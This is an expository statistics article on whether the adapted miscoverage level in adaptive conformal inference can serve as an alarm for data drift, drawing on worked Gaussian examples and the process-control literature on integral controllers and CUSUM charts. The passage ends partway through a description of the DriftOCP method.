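# The adapted miscoverage level in adaptive conformal inference as a drift alarm

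## Conformal prediction sets and the adaptive update

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of plausible outcomes, such as an interval of temperatures or a short list of diagnoses. The user chooses in advance how often these sets may miss the true outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference, a variant for data that arrive one at a time and may change over time. After each observed outcome, the method adjusts a single number, the miscoverage level, to keep the share of missed outcomes near the chosen target. When the data drift, meaning that the process behind them changes, this level moves and the share of misses soon looks normal again.

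An operator who watches only the misses can therefore overlook a drift that has changed the adapted miscoverage level. Few studies have tested whether such changes can serve as an alarm. Most of the evidence is indirect, consisting of derivations from the update rule, theorems about related online methods, and an older engineering literature on processes that a feedback controller holds on target.

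### Split conformal prediction

The most common version of the technique, split conformal prediction, divides the available data into one part for training the model and a calibration set for measuring its errors on cases outside the training data. A nonconformity score measures these errors, and it is larger the worse a candidate outcome fits the model's prediction. For a numerical forecast, the usual score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For image classification, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true class, so a confident wrong answer scores close to 1.

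The user then picks a target level α (for example, 0.1), the share of outcomes the sets may miss. With n calibration scores in ascending order, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set for a new input contains every candidate outcome whose score is at most the cut-off.

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature, and its absolute errors on 19 calibration days, in ascending order, were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8 and 5.1 degrees. With a target miscoverage of α = 0.1, the prediction set extends on each side of the forecast by the error at position 20 × 0.9 = 18, which is 3.8 degrees. A forecast of 21.0 degrees therefore gives a set from 17.2 to 24.8. A target of 0.05 would use the 19th error and widen the set to 15.9 to 26.1. Any target below 0.05 would require a 20th error, and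 since there are only 19, the set would have to include every possible temperature.

The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If tomorrow and the calibration days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their data is equally probable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 errors. It therefore falls among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that draws without replacement from a finite population are too. Under exchangeability, and with negligible ties between scores, the probability of coverage with n calibration points lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For n = 500 and α = 0.1, that is between 90% and 90.2%.

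The same guarantee holds for a bad model, but its prediction sets are wider. The 90% coverage is an average over inputs, so sets that cover 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones reach it if 80% of cases are easy.

A threshold fixed at calibration loses the coverage guarantee as soon as the data stop being exchangeable. If the weather becomes erratic and the forecast errors grow, a threshold of 3.8 degrees no longer covers nine days in ten.

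### The update

Gibbs and Candès keep the scores and the quantile but let the level vary. Write α_t for the adapted level, which takes the place of α at step t, and let the error indicator err_t equal 1 if the set at step t missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. Once the outcome is in, the next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which moves the cut-off up the list of calibration scores and widens the next set. A covered outcome raises the level slightly and narrows the next set. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, an R package for methods of this family, set out the order of events: the interval comes first, then the outcome, then the error indicator, and only then the new level. (They write α for the target coverage instead of the target miss rate, so their formula has its signs the other way round.)

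In their experiments Gibbs and Candès started at α_1 = α and used γ = 0.005, which gave fairly stable trajectories and still let the level follow the shifts in their data. With α = 0.1, a miss then changes the level by 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.0045 and a covered outcome by 0.005 × 0.1 = +0.0005. Nine covered outcomes undo one miss. A calibration set of 999 scores makes the first few steps easy to follow by hand:

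| Step | Adapted level | Position of the cut-off among the 999 scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900 | covered |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 900 | covered |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 899 | missed |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 904 | covered |
| 5 | 0.0970 | 903 | covered |
| 6 | 0.0975 | 903 | … |

The update rule can move α_t below 0 or above 1. When α_t is below 0, the cut-off is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so a miss is impossible and the next update raises α_t. When α_t is above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the next update lowers α_t. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Starting from 0.1 with the step size above, it falls below 0 after 23 misses in a row and reaches 1 after 1,800 covered outcomes in a row.

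With the (n + 1) rule, the prediction set is the whole space at any level below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 calibration scores and 0.05 for the 19 temperatures. Gibbs and Candès leave the (n + 1) correction out of their quantile, so their cut-off stays finite down to level 0.

### The level that the data require

The adaptive level α_t tracks an unobserved quantity, the required level α*. Let M_t(β) be the probability, under the current data distribution, that a prediction set with level β misses the outcome. Then α* is the largest β in [0, 1] for which M_t(β) ≤ α. If M_t is continuous at α*, using that level makes the true miss rate equal the target α. When the data are exchangeable and the calibration set is large, α* is approximately α, but drift moves it away from α.

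The level needed for 90% coverage can move far from 0.1 when the size of the errors changes. Suppose a large calibration set has scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, so that level 0.1 corresponds to a cut-off of 9. If the errors grow by a tenth, new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 11, and 2/11 of them, or about 18%, fall above the old cut-off. Covering 90% now takes a cut-off of 9.9, which corresponds to level 0.01 on the calibration scores. If the errors instead shrink so that new scores lie between 0 and 8, none fall above the old cut-off. A cut-off of 7.2 is then enough for 90% coverage, and the required level rises to 0.28.

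If the errors grow by a fifth, the cut-off would have to be 10.8. This is above every calibration score, so α* drops to 0. The adaptive method can then reach its target average miscoverage only by offsetting the excess misses of ordinary sets with whole-space sets, which never miss.

### Why coverage returns whatever the data do

Adding up the updates from step 1 to step T gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ × [sum over t of (α − err_t)],

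and a rearrangement gives

(average of err_t) − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the absolute value of the right-hand side is at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT). This is the long-run coverage guarantee of Gibbs and Candès. The proof uses only arithmetic on a sequence of zeros and ones and the fact that the whole space always covers the outcome while the empty set never does. It assumes no probability distribution, so the result holds for data that drift, jump or come from an adversary.

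For α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 10,000 steps, the overall miss rate must be within 1.8 percentage points of the target. After 1,000 steps, the margin is 18 points, which is almost no guarantee. Gibbs and Candès still consider the bound approximately tight just after a bad starting value.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time, not to any single prediction. Susmann and colleagues give the extreme example of a method that alternates between infinitely wide and zero-width intervals, which has perfect long-run coverage for a 50% target but no practical use.

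The first form of this equation is more relevant to an alarm. It shows that the change in the level since the start equals −γ times the accumulated coverage error, which is the running sum of (err_t − α). For example, if γ = 0.005 and the level has fallen from 0.1 to 0.055, there have been exactly nine more misses than the target allows.

On real data, coverage recovers over much shorter stretches than the bound guarantees. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of stocks with a model refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days, and compared the adaptive level with a constant one. With the constant level, coverage over two-year windows strayed far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, it stayed within the range that purely random misses at a rate of 10% would produce. The four stocks in their main comparison are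 ones on which the constant level had clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive level did well on all twelve they examined. They also tested both levels on the 2020 US presidential election, ordering about 3,000 counties by time zone to imitate the order of reports on election night. Coverage fell with the constant level when the time zone changed but stayed near 90% with the adaptive one.

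The update also corrects coverage that is too high. *Green SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, calibrated its bounds on short conversations and applied them to long ones. The fixed quantile covered 98.8% of cases against a target of 90%, so the system rejected work it could have accepted. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.02 reduced coverage to 90.0%.

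### Kinds of change and the vocabulary of alarms

"Drift" covers several kinds of change, all of which can affect a clinic that uses a diagnostic model. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the outcome distribution for each input stays the same. Suppose the model's prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older patients, and 80% of patients are younger. Overall coverage is then 90%. If the clinic starts to serve equal numbers of both groups, overall coverage falls to 82.5%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

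Under label shift, the mix of outcomes changes while the input distribution for each outcome stays the same. During an influenza wave, for example, more patients have influenza, but the disease presents as it did before. Misses become more frequent if the model recognises influenza poorly and less frequent if it recognises it well.

Model degradation means the fixed score model fits worse on the same inputs because the relation between inputs and outcomes, or the measurement itself, has changed. For example, a worn scanner that blurs its images needs repair, whereas a new mix of patients may require only fresh calibration data. The update receives only a series of zeros and ones in all of these cases.

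Statisticians judge an alarm by how rarely it fires falsely and how quickly it detects a change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) defines the average run length as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm, and theorists usually measure its average for the worst-case change time.

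Making false alarms rarer also delays detection, as a crude rule for a frozen threshold shows. If misses are independent with probability 0.1 and the alarm fires after two misses in a row, the average run length is 110 steps. If the miss probability rises to 0.3, the alarm takes about 14 steps on average to fire. An operator who finds a false alarm every 110 steps too frequent can require three misses in a row, which raises the average run length to 1,110 steps and the average delay to about 51.

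Better rules reduce the trade-off but do not remove it. For independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. When Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation in Gaussian noise, the delay grew at the rate this theory predicts, which is about 18 extra steps for each tenfold increase in run length. These figures do not apply directly to successive adapted levels, which are far from independent because each is the previous one plus a small step.

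### The question for an alarm

Adaptation undermines any alarm that counts misses. Once the level reaches its new required value, the miss rate is back at 0.1 and three misses in a row are about as rare as before the change. If the rule did not fire during the adjustment, it will now fire only at about its false-alarm rate.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives an example with scores from the language model Qwen on questions with ten answer options. An online conformal method with a 10% target missed 10.1% of answers without drift and 10.2% after a shift to computer science questions. A fixed threshold on the same scores missed 12.6% without drift and 23.6% after the shift, and a separate alarm fired. The online method's miss rate barely changed because the method readjusted its threshold. Can an operator use that readjustment, or the equivalent movement of α_t, as the alarm?

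Such an alarm would need labels. The update uses err_t, which can be computed only once the true outcome is observed, so a change in the inputs cannot affect the level until outcomes for those inputs arrive. Gibbs and Candès limit their method to settings that reveal the outcome at every step. When outcomes arrive late, as in the setting that *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies, the alarm is also late. The same is true of variants that adjust the score cut-off directly instead of the level.

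## How the adapted level moves when the data change

The adapted level is a rescaled running total of coverage errors, so dividing its fall by the step size gives the number of excess misses, meaning misses beyond the share that the target allows. With α_1 = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a level of 0.02 corresponds to 16 excess misses, whether they came in one week or over a year.

Anyone who knows α, γ and the starting level can compute the trajectory from the record of misses, or the misses from the trajectory, so the two contain the same information. The level's only possible advantage as an alarm signal is that it is cumulative, so a small but persistent excess of misses becomes visible.

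The average miss rate moves back toward its target even while the adapted level stays low, because the same excess misses are spread over more steps. If the level falls to 0.02 and stays there, the 16 excess misses raise the average by 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps but by only 0.16 points after 10,000.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives a cap on misses from the running total. If the method issues a whole-space set whenever the level is below 0, total misses never exceed the allowed number by more than α/γ + 1 − α, rounded up. With the values above, the cap is 21, so an alarm that waits for 25 excess misses since the start will never fire, however badly the model fails.

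The conversion from displacement to a number of excess misses assumes a constant step size γ. When γ varies, each error is weighted by the step size at that time, so the same displacement can result from different numbers of misses. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) bounds the coverage error for any sequence of positive step sizes and suggests a schedule that shrinks them while the data are stable and resets them after a suspected shift. Under such a schedule, 16 excess misses could lower the level by 0.08 at one time and by 0.016 at another.

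### Relaxation towards the required level

The running total stops growing because the level feeds back into the chance of a miss. With a fixed calibration set and an unchanging data distribution, the true miss rate M(β) at a given level β is the same at every step. From level α_t, the average next step is

γ(α − M(α_t)).

This is negative above the required level α* and positive below it, so on average the level moves towards α*.

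Near α*, the miss rate is approximately α + c(α_t − α*), where c is the slope of M. Each step then removes a fraction cγ of the remaining distance to α*, leaving (1 − cγ)^k of the original distance after k steps. Gibbs and Candès derive this decay for a miss rate made of two straight lines. They replace each zero or one in the update with its expected value and present the result as the average behaviour of the real update. The calculation also requires the chance of a miss to depend only on the current level, which is true when the calibration set is fixed and outcomes are independent.

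If the calibration scores still match the data, then M(β) = β and the slope is 1. At γ = 0.005, half of any displacement disappears in about 138 steps. After the data change, the slope is usually different, so displacements shrink at a different speed.

A frozen threshold has no such feedback, so its miss rate stays at the new value and its accumulated coverage error grows by the same average amount at every step for as long as the change lasts. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses this growth to detect changes, declaring one when the accumulated error of a given threshold exceeds a limit. A sum with a single starting point can miss a drift that swings back and forth, because the errors cancel, so the paper uses the largest deviation instead. The adapted level is also a sum with a single starting point. A swing that reverses itself returns the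 level to where it was and is visible only in the trajectory in between.

### A worked example: residuals that grow by half

Suppose a model's forecast residuals are Gaussian with mean zero, the nonconformity score is the absolute residual, and the calibration set is large and fixed. The target is α = 0.1. One day the standard deviation of the residuals rises to 1.5 times its old value and stays there. (The figures for this example and its variants are original calculations, not published results.)

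Before the change, the cut-off for level 0.1 is 1.645 standard deviations. The change makes the standard deviation 1.5 times as large, so the same cut-off is now 1.645/1.5 = 1.097 new standard deviations, and a Gaussian residual exceeds it 27.3% of the time. To cover 90% of outcomes again, the cut-off must rise to 1.645 × 1.5 = 2.467 old standard deviations. Only 1.36% of the calibration scores are larger than that, so the required level α* is 0.0136.

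For any level β, let z be the cut-off in old standard deviations, so that Φ(z) = 1 − β/2, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. The new miss rate is

M(β) = 2[1 − Φ(z/1.5)].

Putting this into the average step with γ = 0.005 gives the path below. The last column shows a frozen threshold on the same data.

| Adapted level | Miss rate at that level | Steps since the change | Excess misses, adaptive | Excess misses, frozen |
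|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 27.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.070 | 22.7% | 40 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.050 | 19.1% | 77 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.030 | 14.8% | 135 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.020 | 12.1% | 195 | 16 | 34 |
| 0.015 | 10.5% | 284 | 17 | 49 |

Excess misses accumulate at almost the same rate under the adaptive and frozen thresholds for the first 40 steps. After that, the adaptive total levels off towards 17.3, which is (0.1 − 0.0136)/0.005, while the frozen total keeps growing by about 17 every hundred steps. An alarm set at 20 excess misses would fire after about 116 steps on the frozen threshold, but the average adaptive total never reaches 20. Individual runs vary around these averages because misses occur at random.

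The slope of M is 1.4 at the old level and 3.6 at the required level, α*. The closer the level is to 0, the more a given reduction widens the prediction set, because calibration scores are sparse in the tail. The level covers half the distance to α* in about 63 steps.

The level recovers more slowly than it falls. If someone repairs the fault and the residuals return to their old scale, the slope is 1 again, and the level takes 138 steps to recover half the distance and about 430 to return to 0.09. During the recovery the prediction sets are too wide, at first missing only 1.4% of outcomes. An operator who looks only at the current level could mistake a repaired fault for an ongoing one, although the direction in which the level is moving would distinguish the two.

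A scale factor of 1.5 is modest compared with those in published simulations. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* tests factors of 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and in one set of runs alternates them with the original scale in segments of 800 steps. With a fixed calibration set and γ = 0.005, 800 steps would be long enough for the level in the worked example to settle after the fault, and long enough for it to return almost completely to 0.1 after the original scale resumes.

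### Gradual drift and improvement

Gradual drift need not cause a burst of misses, as an abrupt change does. If α* falls by a small amount v at every step, the adapted level can keep up only if it also falls by v per step on average, which requires a miss rate v/γ above the target.

Suppose the residual scale of the worked example grows from 1 to 1.5 evenly over 2,000 steps. The level ends near 0.0145. The 17 excess misses are now spread over 2,000 steps, so the miss rate averages 10.9% instead of 10%. Few operators would notice that difference in a chart of recent coverage, but the level falls almost as far as it did after the sudden jump. A frozen threshold would have produced about 375 misses over the same steps, instead of the 200 expected at the target rate.

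A theorem of Gibbs and Candès supports this picture under more general conditions. It assumes that an unobserved environment switches between states at random, that the score and the calibration quantiles stay fixed, and that M has a bounded slope in each state. The mean squared distance between the miss rate and the target is then at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the average movement of α* per step, divided by γ. The second is proportional to γ and accounts for random fluctuation of the level. When α* moves slowly, coverage therefore stays near the target for most of the drift. The theorem does not give a detection rate for an alarm on the level.

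Improvements raise the level. If a better sensor cuts the residuals of the example by a third, the two key figures swap, so the miss rate at the old level falls to 1.4% and the required level rises to 0.273. The level rises slowly because a covered outcome moves it only a ninth as far as a miss does. It takes about 250 steps to get halfway to the required level, four times as many as after the deterioration by the same factor. An alarm that triggers only when the level falls would not respond to this change. The change might matter because sets that miss too rarely are wider than they need to be, and a sudden improvement in the scores can also come from a stuck sensor that has become easy to predict.

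How far the level moves also depends on the score. For stock volatility, Gibbs and Candès divided each forecast error by the forecast, so an error of a given size produced a lower score in turbulent markets. Without the division, coverage swung much further from 90%. The required level corresponds to a quantile of the scores, and the division keeps the scores closer to stationary when volatility rises. The level therefore reflects changes that the model and score don't already account for. If the model forecasts a rise in volatility, the level may move little even when the rise is large.

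Gibbs and Candès also tried a smoother update, which replaces the latest error indicator with a weighted average of past ones, with weights that shrink by 5% for each step back in time. The trajectories looked very similar, with less local variation.

### The precedent in process control

Chemical engineers had the same problem decades earlier. A feedback controller measures a product, compares it with a target and adjusts an input such as a valve setting. Statisticians who wanted to detect faults in the plant found that the controller had already compensated for them. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) notes that one line of research interprets the conformal threshold update as a feedback controller, so the engineers' results are relevant here.

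The adapted level most closely resembles integral control, in which the adjustment is a constant times the sum of all past output errors. Here the output error is err_t − α and the constant is −γ. *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* (Tsung, 2001) explains why such a controller hides a lasting shift. In a stable loop, the adjustment eventually settles at a new value. The sum can settle only if the errors added to it average zero, so the output is then back on target. A chart of the output therefore has only a short "window of opportunity" to detect the shift just after it occurs, but the adjustment stays at its new value.

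Tsung also points out that the sum in an integral controller resembles the statistic of a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a standard tool for detecting small lasting shifts. Practical CUSUM charts add up only the part of each error that exceeds an allowance, to reduce false alarms, but the adapted level has no such allowance.

The adjustment may not always be the better signal. Tsung simulated a process under four kinds of disturbance, using for each the controller that minimises the mean squared output error. He added a shift of two standard deviations of the uncontrolled disturbance and set the limits of both charts to give an average run length of about 370. The parameters φ and θ describe how disturbances carry over from one period to the next.

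| φ | θ | Mean delay, chart of the adjustment | Mean delay, chart of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The adjustment chart outperforms the output chart only in the first row, though by a wide margin. The second row's result is less clear than the averages suggest. The shift causes a large initial jump in the output, which the output chart usually catches, but little of the jump remains afterwards. In the one run that Tsung plots for this case, the output chart missed the jump and gave no signal within 50 observations, while the adjustment chart signaled at the 16th. Since engineers seldom know their disturbance process exactly, he recommends monitoring both series together.

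Jiang and Tsui (2002), in *SPC monitoring of MMSE- and PI-controlled processes*, made the same comparison for that type of controller and for the proportional-integral type, which responds to the current error as well as the accumulated error. They found that the robustness of the proportional-integral controller makes unexpected mean shifts hard to detect in the output. They used signal-to-noise ratios to predict how each chart would perform and to choose between them.

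Successive adjustments are correlated, and a common remedy is to forecast each one from the last and chart only the forecast errors. Under the controllers Tsung studied, these errors are proportional to the output, so charting them loses any advantage the adjustment had over the output. The same problem applies to the adapted level. Its successive values differ by γ(α − err_t), so an alarm on its step-to-step changes is equivalent to an alarm on misses.

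#### A controller that left some of the shift visible

*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a working plant that combined control with alarms. General Electric made a polymer resin in batches and had to keep the resin's viscosity near a target. After each batch, the controller set the next dose of catalyst. The dose's deviation from its usual amount was 0.8 times the previous deviation minus 0.4 times the latest viscosity error. The factor of 0.8 made the influence of old errors fade gradually.

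The viscosity controller deliberately omitted integral action, which would have brought the viscosity fully back to target after a lasting shift, because its designers wanted to find such shifts and remove the causes. About a quarter of a lasting shift remained in the viscosity, where a CUSUM chart could detect it. The catalyst and viscosity series contained the same information for anyone who knew the control rule, as the trajectory and the record of misses do, so one chart was enough. Adaptive conformal inference, by contrast, uses integral action. Old errors keep their full weight in the level, so a lasting shift does not change the long-run miss rate as long as α* stays above 0.

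The plant's alarms led people to real faults. One alarm led them to a catalyst valve that left residue in the feed line. Most of the others coincided with thermal events, and an engineering study then confirmed that heat transfer sometimes limited the reaction. Each alarm showed only that the plant now needed a different dose of catalyst to reach the target, so people had to find the cause themselves. The standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35% after the company installed the controller and the chart, though other engineering work was under way at the same time.

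Later work looked at the shape of the response as well as its size. In *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) studied how sudden steps and steady ramps appear in the output and in the adjusted input under variants of proportional-integral-derivative control. They suggest that charting the output and input separately may make a disturbance easier to understand than one combined chart. In the worked example, a step in the residual scale produces a temporary burst of misses, and the level settles at a new value. A ramp produces a slight excess of misses for as long as it lasts, and the level keeps moving.

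### Where the analogy fails

The conformal update receives only a one for a miss or a zero otherwise, so a temperature one degree outside its interval lowers the level exactly as much as a temperature thirty degrees outside. A total failure of the model therefore cannot lower the level any faster than a run of narrow misses. The viscosity controller, by contrast, received a measurement and could respond more strongly to a larger error.

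Large increases in residual scale are also hard to tell apart by the level they lead to, because they all push it close to zero. In the worked example, α* is 0.0136 when the residual scale grows by a factor of 1.5, 0.0010 when it doubles, and below one in a million when it triples. These values look alike on a chart of the level. The initial speed of the fall distinguishes the increases better. It averages 0.0009 per step for a factor of 1.5, 0.0016 for a factor of 2 and 0.0037 for a factor of 8.

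Once the level is stuck near 0, the share of whole-space sets still grows with the size of the change. With 999 calibration scores, the largest is typically about 3.3 old standard deviations. If the residual scale triples, a set with this largest score as its cut-off misses about 27% of outcomes, and the method can keep its average miss rate at 10% only by making nearly two thirds of its sets the whole space. If the scale grows by a factor of 8, the share is about 85%. An operator who plots the level would benefit from plotting this share beside it.

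The two systems also differ in how strongly they respond to an adjustment. In the polymer plant, an extra gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by a roughly constant amount. For the adapted level, the corresponding quantity is the slope of M, which changes with the data. In the worked example, the slope ranges from 1.4 to 3.6 during the deterioration and is 1 during the recovery. The delays that Tsung reports for linear processes with continuous measurements do not apply to adapted levels, and Jiang and Tsui's ratios do not apply without new derivations.

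The last difference favours the conformal operator. Catalyst changes the polymer, so Vander Wiel and colleagues had to use an estimated model to reconstruct what the viscosity would have been without control. The adapted level changes only the prediction set, so the forecasts, outcomes and nonconformity scores are the same as they would have been without adaptation, provided no one acts on the sets in a way that affects the outcomes. An operator can therefore run a frozen threshold on the same scores, alongside the adaptive one, and count the misses that adaptation has prevented.

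## Alarm rules and their false alarms

The adapted level fluctuates by chance even when the data distribution does not change. An alarm rule has to distinguish a real shift in the level from these fluctuations, so its limits depend on how large the fluctuations are.

### The level when nothing changes

Suppose that calibration is ideal, so that a set with level β misses with probability exactly β, and that outcomes are independent. Given the current level α_t, the next distance from the target has mean (1 − γ)(α_t − α) and variance γ²α_t(1 − α_t). Once the distribution of the level has settled, its variance V must be the same before and after an update. The average of α_t(1 − α_t) equals α(1 − α) − V, so

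V = (1 − γ)²V + γ²[α(1 − α) − V],

which gives

V = γα(1 − α)/2.

For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the variance is 0.000225 and the standard deviation is 0.015, which is equivalent to three excess misses. The calculation ignores levels outside the range from 0 to 1, which are extremely rare at this step size.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, proved that under similar conditions the levels form a Markov chain with a stationary distribution, meaning that the next level depends on the past only through the current one. They assume exchangeable scores with a smooth, bounded and perfectly known quantile function. Their theorem shows that, for small γ, the average interval width exceeds that of ordinary conformal prediction by the same variance, γα(1 − α)/2, times the curvature of the quantile function at 1 − α. A varying level widens intervals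 on average because a fall in the level usually adds more width than an equal rise removes.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, gives the corresponding formula for trackers that adjust the score threshold directly, and tests it by simulation. At a step size of 0.05, the predicted standard deviation of the threshold was 0.1132 and the measured one was 0.1140. At a step size of 0.02, they were 0.0716 and 0.0715.

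The level climbs slowly and drops suddenly, because a miss moves it nine times as far as a covered outcome. Its distribution still has a slightly longer upper tail than lower tail, with a skewness of about +0.09 in the example. Misses become rarer as the level falls, which slows any further fall. The probability that the level is more than three standard deviations below the target is therefore about 0.08%, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian distribution.

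Successive levels are also almost identical, with a correlation of 1 − γ = 0.995. The correlation falls to one half only for levels 138 steps apart. The average of 1,000 consecutive levels is about as uncertain as the average of two or three independent ones, so control limits from tables for independent data are useless here.

The average run length can still be computed exactly, because the level can take only certain values. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, every level is a multiple of 0.0005. A covered outcome raises it by one unit and a miss lowers it by nine. Write p_k = 0.0005k for the miss probability at level 0.0005k, and A(k) for the expected number of steps from there to the alarm. Then

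A(k) = 1 + (1 − p_k)A(k + 1) + p_k A(k − 9),

with A = 0 at every level that sets off the alarm. For a lower limit this is a system of about 2,000 linear equations, which a computer solves at once. Any rational α gives such a lattice.

### Limits on the level

The simplest rule fires when α_t falls below a fixed limit. The table gives approximate average run lengths for the chain above, next to the time that the average path takes to reach each limit after the residual scale grows by half. (These and the later figures for this example are original calculations.)

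| Lower limit | Standard deviations below target | Average run length | Steps to reach the limit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | 2 | 2,300 | 40 |
| 0.055 | 3 | 27,000 | 66 |
| 0.040 | 4 | 1.5 million | 102 |

Lowering the limit by one standard deviation delays the alarm by about 30 steps and makes false alarms much rarer. A plain limit on the level works well for this abrupt and fairly large change.

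The alarm works less well when the change is small. If the residual scale grows by only a tenth, the required level is 0.070, so an alarm with a limit of 0.055 fires only when the level falls below that limit by chance. This typically takes several hundred steps.

The table also assumes ideal calibration. With 999 calibration scores, the share above the true 90% quantile varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.0095, and the level settles near that share instead of near 0.1. If the share is two standard deviations too low, the required level is about 0.081 from the start. The average run length for a limit of 0.055 then drops from 27,000 steps to roughly 1,500, even without any drift. Re-centring the limit on the average level over a long stable period removes most of this error.

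#### Time spent below a limit

A rule can ignore brief dips by requiring the level to stay below a milder limit for r steps in a row, or for a given share of the last W steps. Choosing r is difficult because successive levels are correlated. In the drift-free example, the level is below 0.085, one standard deviation under the target, about 16% of the time. If successive levels were independent, each visit below that limit would last 1.2 steps on average. The actual average is about 21 steps, and some visits last for hundreds. An operator who assumes independence and calculates the chance of 20 consecutive low values as 0.16 to the 20th power will therefore get many false alarms that the calculation did not predict.

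The Markov chain gives the correct r if the state also includes the number of steps already spent below the limit. The rule adds at least r steps to the delay. It also keeps firing after a repair, since the level takes hundreds of steps to climb back.

#### A level below 0

An alarm that fires when α_t < 0 needs no tuning, and it means the method has just produced a prediction set that contains every possible outcome. At γ = 0.005, zero is 6.7 standard deviations below the target, so with ideal calibration a false alarm practically never happens.

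The rule is correspondingly insensitive. In the worked example the required level is 0.0136, so once the adapted level has settled, it reaches 0 only through a chance run of misses. The rule suits changes so large that even the highest calibration score is too low a cut-off.

The false-alarm rate of a rule that fires when the adapted level reaches zero also depends heavily on the step size γ. At γ = 0.05 the level's standard deviation is 0.047, so zero is only about two standard deviations below the target. Zaffran and colleagues note that the level has a positive probability of falling to zero or below for every γ, and that infinite intervals can be frequent for some step sizes even when the scores are exchangeable.

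### Sums of misses and sums of levels

Operators who already chart the miss rate over the last L steps can keep doing so, but they need narrower limits. The number of excess misses in the window equals the drop in the level over the window, divided by γ. The level stays within a narrow band, so this number does too, however long the window is. For L = 1,000 in the drift-free example, the miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points. The binomial formula for independent misses gives 0.95 points, so limits based on it are more than twice as wide as they should be.

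Atarmla compared correct and binomial limits on a tracker with windows of 800 steps, after setting both so that neither gave a false alarm in 40 drift-free runs. Under a steady drift that raised the miss rate by 1.6 percentage points, the alarm with correct limits fired in every run and the one with binomial limits fired in 12% of them. When the drift raised the miss rate by 1.2 points, the first alarm still fired in every run and the second never fired. Correct limits do not help once adaptation is complete, because the excess in the window then returns to zero.

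A CUSUM statistic on the level seems to avoid that problem, since the level stays displaced. It adds up the shortfalls,

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (α − α_t) − k),

and fires when C_t exceeds a limit h. But the level is already a sum of errors, so this is a sum of sums. Without the allowance k and the reset to 0, and with α_1 = α, the total shortfall after T steps is

γ × [sum over s < T of (T − s)(err_s − α)].

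A miss from 500 steps ago therefore counts 500 times, and the latest miss that has affected the level counts once.

Textbook settings fail badly on such a series. For independent data, a common design sets k to half a standard deviation and h to five standard deviations, which here gives k = 0.0075 and h = 0.075. If the level stays one standard deviation below its target by chance, the sum grows by 0.0075 per step and crosses the limit within about ten steps. Autocorrelation makes the standard deviation of the total shortfall about 20 times what it would be for independent levels.

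The repeated counting is harmless if the limits allow for it. The total shortfall can be rewritten as

[sum of (err_t − α_t)] − [sum of (err_t − α)].

The second bracket is the accumulated coverage error, which adaptation keeps bounded. Over a long period, a CUSUM on the level therefore mostly measures how far the misses exceed the levels the method was using at the time. A betting test can measure that difference directly, with a known false-alarm probability.

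### A scan of block coverage at a fixed threshold

DriftOCP, the method in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, does not use the adapted level. It holds one score threshold q constant for a round of steps. At each step t, for every earlier start j in the round, it adds up the coverage errors from j to t and divides the absolute total by the square root of the number of steps. This puts short and long blocks on one scale, because the sum of n independent errors typically grows like the square root of n. If the largest ratio exceeds a limit σ, the method declares a drift and starts again with short rounds. Otherwise each round is three times as long as the last, and its threshold comes from the scores of the round before.

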